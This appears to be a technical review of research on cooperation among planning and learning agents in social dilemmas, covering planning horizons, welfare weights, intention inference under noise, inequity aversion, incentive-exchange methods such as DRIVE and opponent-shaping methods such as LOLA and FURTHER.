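When the partner acts too, a planner has to predict the partner's replies as well as the direct results of its own actions. Someone deciding whether to mend a neighbour's fence, for example, might want to know how long the repair will last and whether the neighbour will return the favour. Albarracin and colleagues built a planner that makes both kinds of prediction, and separately varied its horizon, its partner model and its welfare weight λ. They drew different conclusions about foresight in the first version of their paper, published in February 2026, and in the August revision.

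### How the planner chooses an action

The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks the actions with the lowest "expected free energy". *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) describes minimising this quantity, in reinforcement learning terms, as maximising expected reward plus a bonus for actions that are likely to reveal something new. In Albarracin and colleagues' planner, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's own payoff (weight 1 − λ) and the partner's (weight λ), and the bonus is for learning about the partner.

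In every round, the planner goes through the following steps:

1. It updates its partner model with the partner's last move.
2. It lists every possible sequence of its own next H moves. With two moves to choose from, there are 2ᴴ sequences: two for H = 1, four for H = 2 and eight for H = 3.
3. It simulates each sequence round by round. At each step, it predicts how likely the partner is to cooperate, given the history so far, including the moves that it has only simulated.
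4. It calculates both players' expected payoffs in each simulated round, weights them, includes the bonus and adds up the results over the H rounds.
5. It picks a sequence at random, with much higher probabilities for sequences with higher totals, and makes only the first move.
6. It observes what the partner did and starts again.

The partner model consists of many candidate descriptions of the partner. Each has four numbers that represent how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reacts to past moves, how consistently it acts, and how much it cares about the agent. After each of the partner's moves, the candidates that gave that move a high probability gain weight. Until the evidence clearly favours some of them, the agent relies more on a default prediction, which assumes that the partner pursues its own payoff.

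A small example shows what the simulation adds. Suppose that λ = 0.3, H = 2 and the agent expects its partner to cooperate in the current round. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 1. Leaving out the bonus for learning, the four sequences have these totals:

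| Agent's two moves | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Defect, defect | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The agent should defect on the partner who always cooperates and cooperate with the partner who plays tit-for-tat. A myopic agent would defect on both, because it compares only the immediate payoffs, which are 3 for cooperating and 3.5 for defecting. The best plan against tit-for-tat ends with a defection, but the agent keeps postponing that defection by replanning, as it would against grim trigger.

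Each sequence is a fixed list of moves, so a plan cannot include a condition such as "cooperate next time if the partner cooperates now". The agent can still respond to what the partner actually does, because it replans every round. Listing every sequence would take too long for longer horizons, so Albarracin and colleagues suggest searching only some of them.

### When a second step changes the decision

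In the experiments, foresight had a large effect with one kind of partner and almost none with another. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47.0% of rounds with H = 1 and in 94.7% with H = 2, and its payoff also rose. Each game lasted 60 rounds, and Albarracin and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

The payoffs explain why the myopic agent cooperated about half the time. Let q be the probability it gives to the partner cooperating in the current round. The value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is then

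5λ − 1 − q

With λ = 0.3, this equals 0.5 − q, so the agent does the opposite of what it thinks the partner will probably do. Against tit-for-tat, it therefore tends to alternate between cooperating and defecting if it correctly predicts that the partner will copy its last move. Each player then averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 if both always cooperated.

With H = 2, the agent also considers how its current move affects the partner's next one. Defecting on a cooperative partner gains the agent 0.5 now. If the partner then defects instead of cooperating, the best the agent can do in the next round falls from 3.5 to 1.5, a loss of 2. Cooperating is therefore better by 1.5 over the two rounds.

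The partner doesn't have to copy the agent perfectly for this to work. In the example, cooperating is worthwhile once it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 20 to 33 percentage points, depending on how likely the partner was to cooperate anyway. If the partner model predicts no such change, later rounds add the same amount to the totals whether the agent cooperates or defects now. The agent then makes the same choice however far ahead it plans, even if its predictions are perfect.

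When both players were caring planners with the same λ, a longer horizon made little difference. As the horizon grew from one step to three, mutual cooperation fell from 52.9% of rounds to 46.1% at λ = 0.4 and barely changed at λ = 0.5 or more. Albarracin and colleagues explain that these partners reciprocate only weakly, so cooperating now brings little extra cooperation later.

The difference formula shows why the horizon mattered at λ = 0.4 in particular. An agent with that weight is indifferent when it is sure its partner will cooperate, because 5 × 0.4 − 1 − 1 = 0. A small predicted effect on later rounds can therefore determine its choice. At λ = 0.5, the agent prefers cooperation by at least 0.5, whatever it expects from the partner.

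The same formula suggests why the small effect was negative. A partner with λ = 0.4 strongly prefers to cooperate if it expects the agent to defect, but has no preference if it expects the agent to cooperate. So an agent that reliably cooperates can make such a partner slightly more likely to defect, and a planner that looks ahead can take this into account.

So a partner's kindness and responsiveness affect a far-sighted agent differently. A partner that cares a lot about the agent cooperates whatever the agent does, so even a far-sighted agent has no selfish reason to treat it well. A partner playing tit-for-tat gives no weight to the agent's welfare, but an agent that looks at least one round ahead has a selfish reason to cooperate with it.

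Some language models' written reasoning combines the same two elements. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports a game with a 25% chance of ending after each round, in which a Gemini model's partner had cooperated for six rounds.

In the transcript in that 2025 paper, the model estimates that about four rounds remain, guesses that its opponent might play tit-for-tat, and rejects a one-time gain from defection as short-sighted. A written rationale may not match the process that produced the choice, so it is weaker evidence than comparing different planning horizons in a planner whose workings are known.

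### How dividing by the horizon adds noise

In the February version of their paper, Albarracin and colleagues reported that foresight undermines cooperation. At λ = 0.3, mutual cooperation fell from 78.2% with H = 1 to 59.7% with H = 3, which they attributed to the growing temptation to defect over several rounds. But in that version they divided each sequence's total by H, which changes how randomly the agent acts.

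The planner picks each sequence with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly it favours better options. If β is 0, it picks at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the best sequence. Dividing the value by the horizon H has the same effect as dividing β by H, so an agent with a longer horizon chooses more randomly.

Suppose that cooperating is better by 0.5 in every round, the partner doesn't respond to the agent's moves, and β = 4. Foresight should then change nothing. The agent's probability of cooperating is:

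| Horizon | Values added up | Values added up and divided by H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% |

The February results have the pattern that extra randomness would produce. Two agents who flip coins both cooperate in 25% of rounds, and a noisier agent behaves more like a coin flipper:

| λ | Mutual cooperation, H = 1 | Mutual cooperation, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 3.8% |
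| 0.2 | 25.5% | 25.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 59.7% |
| 0.4 | 97.0% | 78.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 88.6% |

Low rates rose, high rates fell, and the rate already close to 25% stayed there. A growing temptation to defect would not explain the rise at λ = 0.1.

The August revision adds up the values without dividing them, and it concludes that planning depth favours neither cooperation nor defection in itself. However, it also contains a separate test with three sets of payoffs and a simpler partner model, in which longer horizons again reduce cooperation. The test's figures for the standard payoffs match the February ones to two decimal places, so they probably still include the division. They are not good evidence that foresight does harm.

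A designer comparing planning horizons can avoid this problem by adding up the values and keeping β fixed. A simple check is to run the planner with a partner who ignores its moves, because any change in behaviour must then come from something other than the partner's replies.

### Concern that a partner can exploit

Albarracin and colleagues also tested whether a good partner model could replace concern for the partner. When two agents had the partner model but no concern for each other (λ = 0), mutual cooperation was effectively zero. With the same model and λ = 0.6, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Learning about a cooperative partner made agents slightly more cooperative if they were nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but agents with a low λ still defected most of the time.

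A selfish agent that looks two steps ahead would still cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. But two such agents don't start out rewarding each other's cooperation, so neither has any reciprocity to learn about when it models the other.

Concern also hurts an agent when its partner doesn't share it. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, the selfish agent came out ahead by about 5 points a round, the largest gap that the payoffs allow. In another test, against a partner that always defected, the caring agent earned 0 points a round and the partner earned 5. The caring agent cooperated even though it predicted the partner's defections almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.001 (0 is a perfect forecast).

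The objective explains this behaviour. An agent with λ = 0.6 values giving the partner 5 points at 0.6 × 5 = 3, and mutual defection at only 1. The pair also earn more in total this way (5 points a round) than if both defected (2 points). If the designer meant the partner's welfare to count that much, the agent is doing what the designer asked. But the partner has no reason to stop defecting, and the agent may run out of the resources it needs to help anyone.

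Looking further ahead would not protect the agent, because a partner that always defects will do so whatever the agent does. Choosing a different fixed λ would not solve the problem either. By the difference formula, a myopic agent cooperates with a sure defector if λ is above 0.2, but with a sure cooperator only if λ is above 0.4. With these payoffs, any fixed weight high enough to sustain cooperation with a good partner also makes the agent cooperate with a bad one. Weights between 0.2 and 0.4 are worse still, because the agent then cooperates with defectors but not with cooperators.

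Albarracin and colleagues propose making the agent's concern for its partner, λ, depend on how much the partner seems to care in return, but they do not implement this in the paper. It could work well with their existing partner model, which already estimates the partner's own weight. An agent could start with λ = 0.6, lower it after persistent exploitation and raise it again if the partner's behavior improved. A partner who understood this rule would also have a selfish reason to cooperate.

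But an agent whose concern is conditional can fail the people who most need help. A patient who is too ill to return a favour has the same record as someone who refuses to, so an agent that judges partners only by their actions may abandon both. A designer could apply the condition only to partners who can choose whether to return a favour, but the agent would then need information about their abilities as well as their behaviour.

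How far the weight falls also matters. If it drops to 0, the agent stops giving to the exploiter but also becomes willing to harm it for even a tiny gain. With these payoffs, a weight of 0.1 would be low enough to stop the gifts, and the agent would still avoid harming the exploiter if it gained nothing by doing so.

An agent with conditional concern can also mistake an accident for hostility. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of going wrong. A partner who always means to cooperate then has a 36% chance of getting through 20 rounds without defecting, so an agent that stopped caring about a partner at the first defection would stop caring about most well-meaning partners within those 20 rounds.

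### Telling accidents from hostility

Mahadew and Shock studied accidental moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player's intended move flips with probability ε. Their agents care only about their own payoffs. One kind of agent treats the partner's visible move as unreliable evidence of the partner's hidden intention, while the comparison agent assumes every move was intended. The main experiments lasted 5,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each condition.

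When the first kind of agent observes a defection, it weighs two explanations. Let p be the probability, learned from experience, that a partner who was cooperating still intends to cooperate. The probability that the defection was an accident is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

With ε = 0.10 and p = 0.907, the probability that the defection was an accident is 52%, so the agent forgives. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.761, it is 36%, and the agent concludes that the partner probably meant to defect. More noise makes an accident more likely, but here it also reduces the agent's trust in the partner, and the loss of trust has the larger effect.

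Mahadew and Shock then extend the test to a window of h rounds, which they identify with the agent's planning horizon. The agent compares a partner who intended to cooperate throughout the window, which has a prior probability of pʰ, with one who was hostile throughout. It forgives up to k* defections, where

k* = ½(h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)), rounded down

The table gives k* and pʰ for pairs of agents that both infer intentions, using the values of p that the agents had learned by round 500:

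| Window | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 forgiven, 95% | 1 forgiven, 91% | 0 forgiven, 76% |
| 3 rounds | 1 forgiven, 87% | 1 forgiven, 75% | 1 forgiven, 44% |
| 5 rounds | 2 forgiven, 79% | 2 forgiven, 61% | 2 forgiven, 26% |
| 10 rounds | 5 forgiven, 62% | 4 forgiven, 38% | 4 forgiven, 7% |

A longer window lets the agent forgive more accidental defections, but the partner is less likely to have meant well in every round of it. With five rounds and ε = 0.15, a partner who always meant to cooperate would stay within the limit of two defections 97.3% of the time, and a hostile one only 2.7% of the time. The agent can therefore still tell the two apart reliably, but it stops cooperating because it now considers it unlikely that a partner would mean well in all five rounds.

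In the experiments, pairs of these agents cooperated in about 80% of rounds at ε = 0.05, 60% at 0.10 and 25% at 0.15. According to Mahadew and Shock, the collapse begins when an accident makes one agent suspect hostility, so it defects on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises the hostile intention and retaliates. Both then record more deliberate defections, which lowers p and makes them less forgiving after the next accident. The comparison agents declined more gradually and did better than the intention-inferring agents after the collapse.

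No such collapse occurred against tit-for-tat, whose rule cannot change however suspicious the agent becomes. Against this partner, the agent that inferred intentions did better than the comparison agent until the noise was too high for either to cooperate much. Part of its advantage may come from knowing the true value of ε, which Mahadew and Shock did not give to the comparison agent.

The theory treats each window as entirely cooperative or entirely hostile, although a real partner may mix the two. Mahadew and Shock checked a version with mixed windows and found that the limit changed by at most one defection. But some of the limits in that check differ from those their formula gives for the same settings, which makes the result less reassuring.

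It is also doubtful that the planning horizon itself had the effect the theory describes. The cooperation rates for five-round windows (80%, 60% and 25%) are very close to the values of pʰ in the table (79%, 61% and 26%), but as Mahadew and Shock acknowledge, three points cannot establish the relationship. Their shorter tuning runs are evidence against it. At ε = 0.10, pʰ falls from 61% to 38% when the window grows from five rounds to ten, yet the best-tuned agents cooperated in 74% of rounds with either horizon. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agents may have learned different values of p at different horizons.

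The effect may be weak partly because remembering and planning are separate. These agents update their beliefs after every round, however far ahead they plan, so even a myopic agent can use a long record to judge whether a defection was an accident. A designer can combine a long memory for judging the partner with a shorter planning horizon for choosing actions.

The planning horizon did matter against tit-for-tat. Without noise, agents that planned one step ahead almost never reached mutual cooperation, while those that planned three steps ahead reached it in up to 96% of rounds. Planning five or ten steps ahead added almost nothing more. This agrees with Albarracin and colleagues' result, but the jump is larger because Mahadew and Shock's agents have no concern for the partner that would make them cooperate even when they are short-sighted.

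How often the agents revised their model of the partner had a much larger effect on cooperation than planning beyond three steps. At ε = 0.05, pairs with a five-step horizon cooperated in 82% of rounds if they revised the model every 50 rounds, but in only 16% if they revised it every five rounds. Frequent revision makes the agents react to short runs of bad luck, but agents that revise less often take longer to recognise a partner who really is exploiting them.

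The agents' initial assumptions mattered most when accidents were common. At ε = 0.15, pairs that initially expected reciprocity cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for pairs with no initial expectation and 14% for pairs that expected defection. This is a reason for an agent with conditional concern to start with some trust and withdraw it slowly, at least when it can withstand a few rounds of exploitation.

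Even accurate inference did not make these agents considerate. When there was any noise, they learned to exploit win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after both players make the same move. An agent that always defects against it alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3 a round, the same as under mutual cooperation. The partner's average falls from 3 to 0.5. Apart from the effects of noise, the agent gains nothing from this exploitation, so even a very small weight on the partner's welfare would make it prefer cooperation.

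## Learning far-sighted policies from experience

A planner needs a model that predicts the results of each action. An agent without one can try actions, observe what happens to its partner and gradually learn which actions help later. Yoshida and Man used PPO to train coupled agents this way, and the agents learned to deliver food. Learning is harder when the benefit comes long after the action, or when the partner is learning too.

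### Learning from one delayed benefit

In temporal-difference learning, the agent stores an estimated value V for each situation. After every step, it compares the old estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then adds a fraction of this error δ, called the learning rate, to V(s).

In Yoshida and Man's five-position grid, an agent at the food needs six actions to feed its partner. Suppose that a delivery brings a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0. The first delivery changes only the value of the situation just before passing the food. During the second delivery, the last move leads to a situation that already has a value, so the value before that move rises too:

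| Next action | After 1 delivery | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| First move left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Second move left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Third move left | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Fourth move left | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pass | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Each delivery spreads the benefit back by one action, so picking up food gains no value until the sixth delivery. The first delivery also has to happen by chance. An agent that chooses at random among its five actions at each step gets all six steps right once in 15,625 attempts on average.

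The agent can learn faster by waiting k steps before each update, then using the k rewards it received plus the estimated value of the situation it has reached. With k = 6, a single delivery raises the value of picking up food to 0.30. But each update is also noisier, because the sum of six rewards includes the randomness of all six steps.

### A separate value estimate for each agent

An actor-critic method splits the learner into an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. After each action, the critic calculates the advantage, which is how much better the result was than the critic's estimate. The actor then makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

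A considerate agent can have one critic for its own return and one for each partner's, and combine their advantages using the welfare weights:

A = A_self + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

The justification for this design is mathematical rather than experimental. The considerate agent's objective is a weighted sum of returns, so the combined advantage is exactly the advantage for that objective, as long as all the critics use the same γ.

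In the choice between a hot meal (1 for the partner now, 0.2 for the agent) and a stove repair (0.6 for the partner at each of the next three steps), accurate critics give these advantages to an agent that currently picks each option half the time:

| Action | Agent's advantage | Partner's advantage, γ = 0.9 | Partner's advantage, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | +0.10 | −0.23 | +0.50 |
| Repair | −0.10 | +0.23 | −0.50 |

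With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the repair has a combined advantage of +0.13, so the agent learns to repair the stove. It does so for any w above 0.43. With γ = 0, it learns to bring the meal no matter how large w is.

A single critic trained on the weighted sum of rewards would lead to the same choices. Separate critics let the designer see whose welfare led the agent to choose an action, and give the agent a starting point for learning if the designer changes w. They also work when the objective is the product of the recipients' average returns. The weight on each recipient's advantage is then the product of the others' average returns. If two recipients have average returns of 4 and 9, the first gets a weight of 9 and the second a weight of 4.

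Training a partner's critic requires measuring or estimating the partner's welfare at every step, for as long as the agent's actions affect it. If the measurements stop when the agent leaves, the critic never learns about harm that occurs afterward. The critic also needs to observe whatever predicts later welfare, such as whether the stove works. After training, the actor can choose actions without measuring welfare, but it still relies on the partner behaving as it did in training.

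### Two difficulties in long dilemmas

Agents that share a resource have trouble learning restraint because the sacrifice is immediate, while the benefit comes much later and is spread over everyone. Suppose one of five agents gives up an apple now to clean a river, which produces 10 more apples 50 steps later that the five share equally. Its own share is 2 apples, worth 1.21 now with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but only 0.15 with γ = 0.95, so a selfish agent needs patience. If cleaning produces only 4 apples, its share is 0.8, less than the apple it gave up, so it also needs some concern for the other four agents.

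Even a patient agent has to notice the benefit of cleaning. If its rewards vary randomly by about 0.5 apples per step, the total over 50 steps varies by about 3.5. The agent would need roughly 25 trials with cleaning and 25 without to distinguish a gain of 2 apples from luck.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to ease both difficulties by giving agents a dislike of unequal rewards. Groups of five agents collected apples in two grid games. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the river. In Harvest, a picked apple regrows faster when more apples are nearby, and never when there are none. In both games, an agent could pay 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

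Each agent learned from its own reward rᵢ minus two penalties:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here N is the number of agents, and e is a fading record of each agent's recent rewards. The record is necessary because agents rarely eat at the same moment. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, if one agent's record is 3 and the other four agents' records are 1, guilt lowers the leader's reward by 0.1 per step and envy lowers each of the others' by 2.5.

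Selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, but envy didn't help. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river, and the group collected far more apples. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent out of five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined agents that took too many. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

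When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalties worked because they came soon after the selfish act, so the agents could learn to avoid that act without foreseeing a later collapse or tracing it back to its cause.

However, an agent can dislike inequality without caring about others. In a smaller game, one player started with twice as many apples as its neighbour, and the neighbour could press a button to destroy any apples not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. In a similar game, guilty agents gave away apples from their own supply, but selfish agents could exploit them. Guilt therefore worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

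### Rewarding the total, and sharing it fairly

A simpler idea is to give every agent the group's total reward. This aligns their goals but can leave some of them idle. Hughes and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem and trace it to work by Sunehag and colleagues. An agent that does nothing still gets credit for what the others collect. If it tries something new and gets in a skilled partner's way, the total falls, so it learns to stay out of the way.

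The total reward is also a noisy signal. If five agents' rewards vary independently by the same amount, their total varies √5 times as much as one agent's reward, so an agent learning from the total needs five times as many trials to detect an effect of the same size.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues tested group rewards directly in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The paper appeared online in 2026 but carries the date of a 2022 conference. Their own agents learned from a combination of both agents' returns:

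u = (αR_selfᵖ + (1 − α)R_otherᵖ)^(1/p)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, so λ = 1 − α. With p = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and smaller values of p penalise inequality. With equal weights and p = 0.2, for example, returns of 8 and 2 count as 4.2, while 5 and 5 count as 5. The formula uses returns, which include later rewards, whereas inequity aversion compares rewards already received.

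The researchers trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. They set α to 0.3 and p to 0.2, and ran each method ten times for 50,000 episodes:

| What the agents learned from | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step | Time spent cleaning (sum for both) | Equality of rewards (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
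| Group average | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

With group rewards, one agent always did the cleaning and the other took almost all the apples. The cleaning agent's objective did not penalize this unequal split. In a further test, lowering p made both the rewards and the work more equal without clearly changing the total amount of cleaning.

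In Harvest, the agents with combined preferences collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with group rewards, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. This evidence is weaker because each method had only one random seed. The other methods reached about the same level early in training and then got worse as their agents became better at stripping the field.

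These comparisons do not isolate the effect of fairness or of looking ahead, because the new agents combined three features: they gave their partner more than twice the weight they gave themselves, used future returns and penalised inequality. Wei and colleagues also report that a partner's reward distracts the agent and slows learning when the agent's actions have little effect on that reward.

### Changing the immediate incentives

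A designer can let agents reward or penalise one another immediately, instead of waiting for them to discover a delayed harm. The size of these incentives has to suit the game's payoffs. For example, in a method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. This supports cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. A token of 1 is enough with the usual payoffs, but it has to be worth 10 if every payoff is ten times as large.

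*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, a method that avoids fixed amounts. An agent that does at least as well as its critic predicted reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

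Suppose one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator, earning 5 while the cooperator earns 0. The defector sends 5, the cooperator replies with 0 − 5 = −5, and the adjusted rewards are 0 for the defector and 5 for the cooperator. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, even for a myopic agent. If all payoffs double, the differences double too, so cooperating is still better.

The reversal is complete only when the exploitation is persistent. If the partner's average is 3 because both have been cooperating, a single defection brings back a difference of −2, and the defector ends up with about 3, the same as if it had cooperated.

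Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and in Harvest with 12 agents. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the coin games and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the size of the rewards during training, for example by steadily raising them to five times their original value or shrinking them to about 2% of it. DRIVE's results barely changed. MATE held up only when rewards rose steadily in Harvest, and it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. When the rewards oscillated and briefly fell close to zero, DRIVE's cooperation dipped too, but it recovered.

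Only Harvest tests delayed harm, because taking someone else's coin hurts them at once. DRIVE also relies on honest reports. A defector that never sends its reward avoids the penalty, and false replies can punish a cooperative agent. The adjustments affect only what agents learn, so they don't undo the harm to an exploited partner, even if that partner gets a learning reward of 5.

In *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange no messages and get no reward for cooperating. Each agent has a trust level between −1 and 1, which rises after favourable outcomes, falls after harmful ones and drifts towards its long-run average. Trust affects how much an agent explores and how readily it repeats cooperative actions.

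The most demanding test was a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform with four portions of food moves down from the top, and each agent may take up to two, so the top two agents can starve the others. The agents change floors at random after each round. Trust-based agents succeeded more than 90% of the time, while two basic learning methods never reached stable cooperation. After 200 episodes in which the researchers forced everyone to be greedy, the trust-based agents took about 3,000 episodes to succeed more than 90% of the time again.

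The comparison is limited because neither baseline was designed for social dilemmas. The success rate was also high from the start of training, so the agents' initial settings may explain much of it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, the trust-based agent had the highest success rate, but Chen and colleagues defined success as averaging more than 2.5 points a round. By that definition, an agent that exploits an unconditional cooperator succeeds, because it gets 5 points a round while its partner gets 0.

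### Partners who are learning too

When the partner is learning too, the agent can deliberately influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent isn't an opponent. The best-known early method is LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains, a LOLA agent includes the partner's learning rule in its own update. It therefore accounts for how its behaviour will change the partner's next update, while an ordinary learner tries to improve only against the partner's current policy.

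LOLA has to assume that its partner follows a particular learning rule, and it looks only one or a few updates ahead. A later method, M-FOS, treats a long series of partner updates as a single game and learns by trial and error how to influence them.

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even these methods are short-sighted, because they consider only a limited number of updates or discount the future. Their method, FURTHER, treats the partner's policy, which changes as the partner learns, as part of the state. A neural network infers that policy from the partner's actions. The agent then maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends on the policies the partner eventually settles into.

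One of their experiments shows why this matters. Two players choose between B and S. If both choose B, the agent gets 2 and the partner 1. If both choose S, the agent gets 1 and the partner 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. The partner is a simple learner that initially prefers S. The agent can give in by choosing S and get 1 at every step, or keep choosing B and get nothing until the partner switches. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, holding out is worthwhile only if the partner switches within 6 steps, and with γ = 0.99, within 68. If the agent maximizes its average reward instead, any finite wait is worthwhile.

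FURTHER consistently held out until the partner switched to B. LILI, a method that models the partner's learning but discounts rewards, often gave in. It did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor tested, and its learning became unstable as the factor approached 1. When two FURTHER agents played a game in which they could settle on either 4 or 8 points each, they consistently reached 8, while the other methods sometimes got stuck at 4. In simulated robot sumo wrestling, FURTHER won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against a method that ignores the opponent's learning.

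More recent work has made shaping simpler. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a formula called Advantage Alignment, which resembles the sum of critics' advantages but weights the partner's advantage by a constant times the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. Unlike a fixed welfare weight, this weight can change sign. The agent favours actions that help the partner when things have recently gone better than expected for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner when they have gone worse.

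Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to shape each other without any special formula. They trained agents to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma while remembering the whole game. Half the games were against another learning agent and half were against randomly generated fixed strategies, and the agents were not told which. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told them whom they were facing.

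Weis and colleagues explain this in stages. An agent that faces partners with many strategies learns to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. A second agent can exploit this by behaving in a way that leads the first to cooperate even on unfair terms. When two exploiters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers reproduced each stage separately, running each experiment ten times.

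### Shaping a partner for its own good

All these shaping methods serve the agent's own reward, and the partner benefits only when that also helps the agent. In the game with B and S, FURTHER leaves the partner with no reward for a period and then with 1 per step, down from 2. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, an exploiter cooperates with its equal but takes advantage of a partner that only adapts, and a patient or a child is usually in that weaker position.

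If the agent also counts the partner's reward with weight w, settling on B is worth 2 + w per step and settling on S is worth 1 + 2w. The agent prefers B only if w is below 1. With w = 1, both outcomes are worth 3 and waiting only loses reward, so an agent that counts rewards along the way should give in at once.

Shaping could also help a partner learn something useful, although the experiments above did not test this. Suppose a helper's cooking gives its partner 3 units of welfare a day. If the helper teaches the partner to cook, the partner gets 1 unit a day for ten days and 4 units a day from then on. Teaching yields more discounted welfare only if γ is above about 0.96, so a short-sighted helper would keep cooking and leave the partner dependent.

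An agent that maximises average reward would teach the partner even if the lessons took ten years, because a temporary loss has no effect on an average taken over an infinite future. Kim and colleagues' practical algorithm gives some weight to rewards along the way, but it does not guarantee that the partner can bear the loss. It would be safer to require that the partner's condition never fall below a set minimum.

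The choice of welfare measure matters more when the agent can influence what the partner learns. If the agent is rewarded for the partner's reported satisfaction, it may raise that satisfaction by teaching the partner to expect less. The designer therefore needs a measure that the agent cannot change by lowering the partner's expectations, such as the partner's health.

### Settings that affect training

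The discount factor and the length of an episode both limit how much delayed harm an agent can learn about. Suppose agents can either strip a field, which yields 1 apple per step for 100 steps and then nothing, or harvest it carefully, which yields 0.4 apples per step indefinitely. In a 200-step episode, stripping yields 100 apples and careful harvesting 80, so even an agent that doesn't discount learns to strip the field. Careful harvesting yields more only in episodes longer than 250 steps.

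With γ = 0.99, stripping the field is better however long the episode lasts, and careful harvesting is better only when γ is above about 0.995. But higher values make the critic harder to train, as LILI's instability shows, so γ should be no higher than the delay requires.

If an episode ends only because the simulation has a step limit, the agent should add the critic's value estimate for the final state to its return. Otherwise it learns that nothing after the last step matters. The agent also shouldn't observe how many steps are left, unless the real interaction has a known end.

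Extra rewards can make delayed benefits easier to learn, but they can change which policy is best. If an agent in the grid gets 0.1 for every step towards its partner with food, it can earn more by pacing back and forth than by delivering. A safer method gives every state a score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. If Φ is 0.1 for each position that the food has moved towards the partner and γ is 0.9, the second step forward earns 0.08 and stepping back again loses 0.11. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to minus the starting state's Φ, as long as Φ is 0 at the end. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy does not change.

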